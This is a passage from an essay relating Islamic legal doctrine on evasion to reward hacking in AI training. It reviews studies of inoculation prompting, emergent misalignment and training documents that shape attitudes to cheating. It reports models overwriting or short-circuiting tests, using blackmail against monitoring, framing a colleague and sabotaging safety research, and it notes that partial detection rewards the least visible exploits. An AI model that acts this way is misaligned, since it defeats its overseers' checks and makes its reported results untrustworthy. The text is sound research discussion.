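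The Malikis would have recognised both methods. Ibn Taymiyya would probably have accepted them for deciding who pays, but his rule requires an actual aim. Ayres and Balkin also start from the premise that present AI systems have no intentions in the human sense. Their proposal does not need that premise, because an objective standard works just as well for a system that has such intentions.

### Discarding the score

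Evaluators already void exploits without asking what the model intended. When METR measured o3's abilities, it counted the exploits it detected as failures. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed a model one test for each programming problem and hid two others. They counted a solution as reward hacking if it passed the visible test and failed the hidden ones, whatever the reason. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A correct program could not pass these tests, so a pass indicated an exploit.

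In training, this policy works only if the developer catches enough of the exploits. In the running example, an honest attempt passes 40% of the time. Suppose the developer catches a share *d* of the attempts that alter the tests and scores them 0 instead of 1. Altering the tests then earns 1 − *d* on average, and the expected change in the log-odds of doing it becomes:

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *d* − 0.4) = *p*(1 − *p*)(0.6 − *d*)

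The exploit keeps spreading unless the developer catches more than 60% of cases. Catching half of them only slows it down.

Partial detection also favours the exploits that are hardest to see. Suppose the model has two ways of cheating, and the developer catches the first 90% of the time and the second 30%. Their average rewards are 0.1 and 0.7. Training will make the first rarer than an honest attempt and the second more common, so the developer sees fewer exploits while the model cheats more.

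A score of 0 is close to voidness in the jurists' sense because, under the basic formula, an attempt that earns 0 has no effect on the weights. The exploit becomes rarer only because honest passes are reinforced. But many newer methods compare each score with the average for the same task, and under those a 0 counts against the behaviour.

Voiding settles what a score is worth, but it is much less useful for predicting what the model will do elsewhere. Two models with equally worthless scores can behave quite differently on other tasks.

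### The same exploit with permission

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known evidence in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about several exploits, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks that were vulnerable to them. One exploit ended the program before the tests could fail, and another made every comparison return equal. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in situations unrelated to passing tests, where they reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to general misconduct "emergent misalignment".

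The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat almost every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Such a line is called an inoculation prompt, and developers remove it after training.

Jose and Stastny found the same pattern in Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They scored its wider misbehaviour by averaging ten measures, eight of which were ratings of simulated conversations. In the other two, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it, or frame a colleague for a breach of financial rules to gain influence. Across five training runs per condition, models that learned to cheat without permission misbehaved more than before. Models that cheated under a prompt that called cheating aligned behaviour scored about the same as models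 that had never learned to cheat. So did models trained on versions of the tasks with the loopholes closed, which is the more obvious remedy when a developer knows where the loopholes are.

A replication at the UK AI Security Institute gave less clear results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained the small open model Olmo-7B six times with different prompts. Some prompts forbade or condemned the exploits, some allowed or requested them, and the rest did neither. The model learned to cheat under all six, soonest when asked to. On the tests about monitoring and the colleague, it misbehaved most often after training with permission, contrary to Anthropic's result. But each prompt had only one run, and most of the rates were low. Someone replying to a reader's comment on the post conceded that these results support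 few conclusions.

Other researchers tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by training Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a wide variety of exploitable coding tasks. Both models came to cheat often but did not misbehave more widely. Partway through, the researchers added a prompt that called cheating profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable. Cheating dropped briefly and then recovered. The models did not mention the prompt, and their behaviour elsewhere hardly changed. If breaking an explicit prohibition generally corrupted a model, this experiment should have shown it.

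The prohibition therefore seems to have a much less consistent effect than the permission. This may be partly because models differ in how closely they associate cheating on tests with other wrongdoing. Golechha and colleagues suggest that weaker open models may associate the two less strongly than Claude does.

### What the permission changes

The experiments do not establish that the models trained without permission knew they were doing wrong, or that permission cleared their conscience. Permission changes the rule that the exploit might evade, but it need not change what the model is trying to do. If the law let a woman whose husband had divorced her three times go straight back to him, a man who married her to help her return would not be evading anything, though his intention might be the same. Similarly, a model may alter the tests in order to pass them under either prompt.

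Experiments with supervised fine-tuning are stronger evidence for this, because the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else has written. It does not discover the exploit, choose it or get rewarded for it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on examples of insecure code and of reward hacking, and both made the models misbehave more widely. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts largely prevented this. The models had no plan of their own in the training examples, so misbehaviour can spread, and be prevented, without one.

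That sentence also doesn't permit the model to do anything, and if it were said to a person as an accusation, we would expect it to make him worse. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model treats the bad examples as signs of malice and shifts its general character to match. If the prompt already states the malice, that accounts for the examples, so there is less pressure in training to change the model's character generally. On this account, the intention that matters is the one the examples suggest their writer had.

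Their own results give some reason to doubt the word "malice". They also trained a model to express unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The same prompt about an evil assistant reduced this effect. Perhaps the model associates odd tastes with odd characters, but such tastes don't imply a wicked purpose.

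Wichers and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, entirely on solutions that cheated. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on the visible test, the model cheated less afterwards than one trained with ordinary prompts. With two of the four such prompts, it also solved more problems correctly than before training, presumably because it still learned the programming. Instructions on unrelated subjects worked much less well. In most of their other experiments, the prompts that provoked the bad behaviour most strongly before training also tended to be the best at preventing models from learning it.

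In a comment on the blog post *Inoculation prompting*, someone who worked on the project describes giving up the original theory that the prompt keeps the model obedient by making the exploit something it was told to do. The newer idea is that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training doesn't strengthen a cheating character. This idea fits the evil-assistant prompt better, and it moves the result further from the jurists' reasoning because it gives permission no special role.

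A more mundane possibility is that a model may also learn to behave in a certain way when a certain prompt is present. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven versions of the method and found that a behaviour can become tied even to a fixed, arbitrary prompt. When they varied the wording, the desired behaviour spread more widely again, but so did some of the unwanted behaviour.

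This cannot be the whole explanation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Prompts that described the unwanted trait worked better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained even when the prompt was present during testing.

But the protection can also be weaker than tests suggest. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models that seemed cured misbehaved again when a question resembled their training. A sentence in the style of the inoculation prompt could trigger this, even if it meant the opposite. They also tested models trained to write insecure code for users who said they wanted it for teaching. Earlier tests had found nothing wrong with such models, but GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers when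 the questions included similar references to teaching. Training on the model's own answers reduced the problem without removing it.

The result suggests that the prompt partly confined the bad behaviour to certain cues and did not teach the model that the behaviour was innocent. A person who really believed an act was allowed would not turn malicious on hearing a sentence that sounded like the permission. A developer who tests only with ordinary questions could easily miss the bad behaviour.

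### Teaching a model what to think of cheating

Jose and Stastny asked whether developers could give the permission before training instead of repeating it in every prompt. They generated about 56,000 documents, such as imitation news articles, explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. After training on these, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this view in debate and rated its own exploits more kindly.

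The model that had seen the documents was then allowed to learn to cheat, and it misbehaved more widely than the models that had never seen them. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in the four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others, where a higher score means more misbehaviour. A model's statement that it considers an exploit acceptable is therefore poor evidence of how learning the exploit will affect it.

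Documents can steer later training in other cases. When Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with judging acts by their consequences, learning to cheat made the model reason that way more often. They think it is easier for documents to form a new association than to override an old one, such as the link between cheating and general bad character. They tested only one model on one set of tasks, and a larger or better-designed collection of documents might do more.

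*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, an earlier Anthropic study, showed that a model can become more inclined to cheat without ever being rewarded for it. Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote one set of documents describing Claude as prone to reward hacking and another describing it as never doing so, with no examples of the behaviour in either set. They call the work preliminary.

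| Largest model tested | Responses that hacked the reward | Responses that reasoned about getting reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the documents | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| After documents saying Claude hacks | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| After documents saying Claude never hacks | 3.5% | 2.2% |

In the last row, the model hacked less but reasoned about reward more, apparently because some of the documents explained that following the user's wishes is the best way to earn reward. Talk of reward is therefore not necessarily a sign of evasion.

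Serious cheating remained rare. A smaller model, Claude Haiku, tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of programming tasks after training on the documents that described Claude as a cheat, compared with 0.02% without them. Realistic further training reduced this to about zero, but some milder effects persisted, including a tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear about politics.

Hu and colleagues also took models in which later training had nearly eliminated reasoning about reward, and put them through a simple exercise that encouraged reward hacking. All of them began to hack more, but those trained much earlier on documents saying that Claude cheats also reasoned about reward much more than the rest. A developer who only counted and voided the exploits would have missed this effect of the documents.
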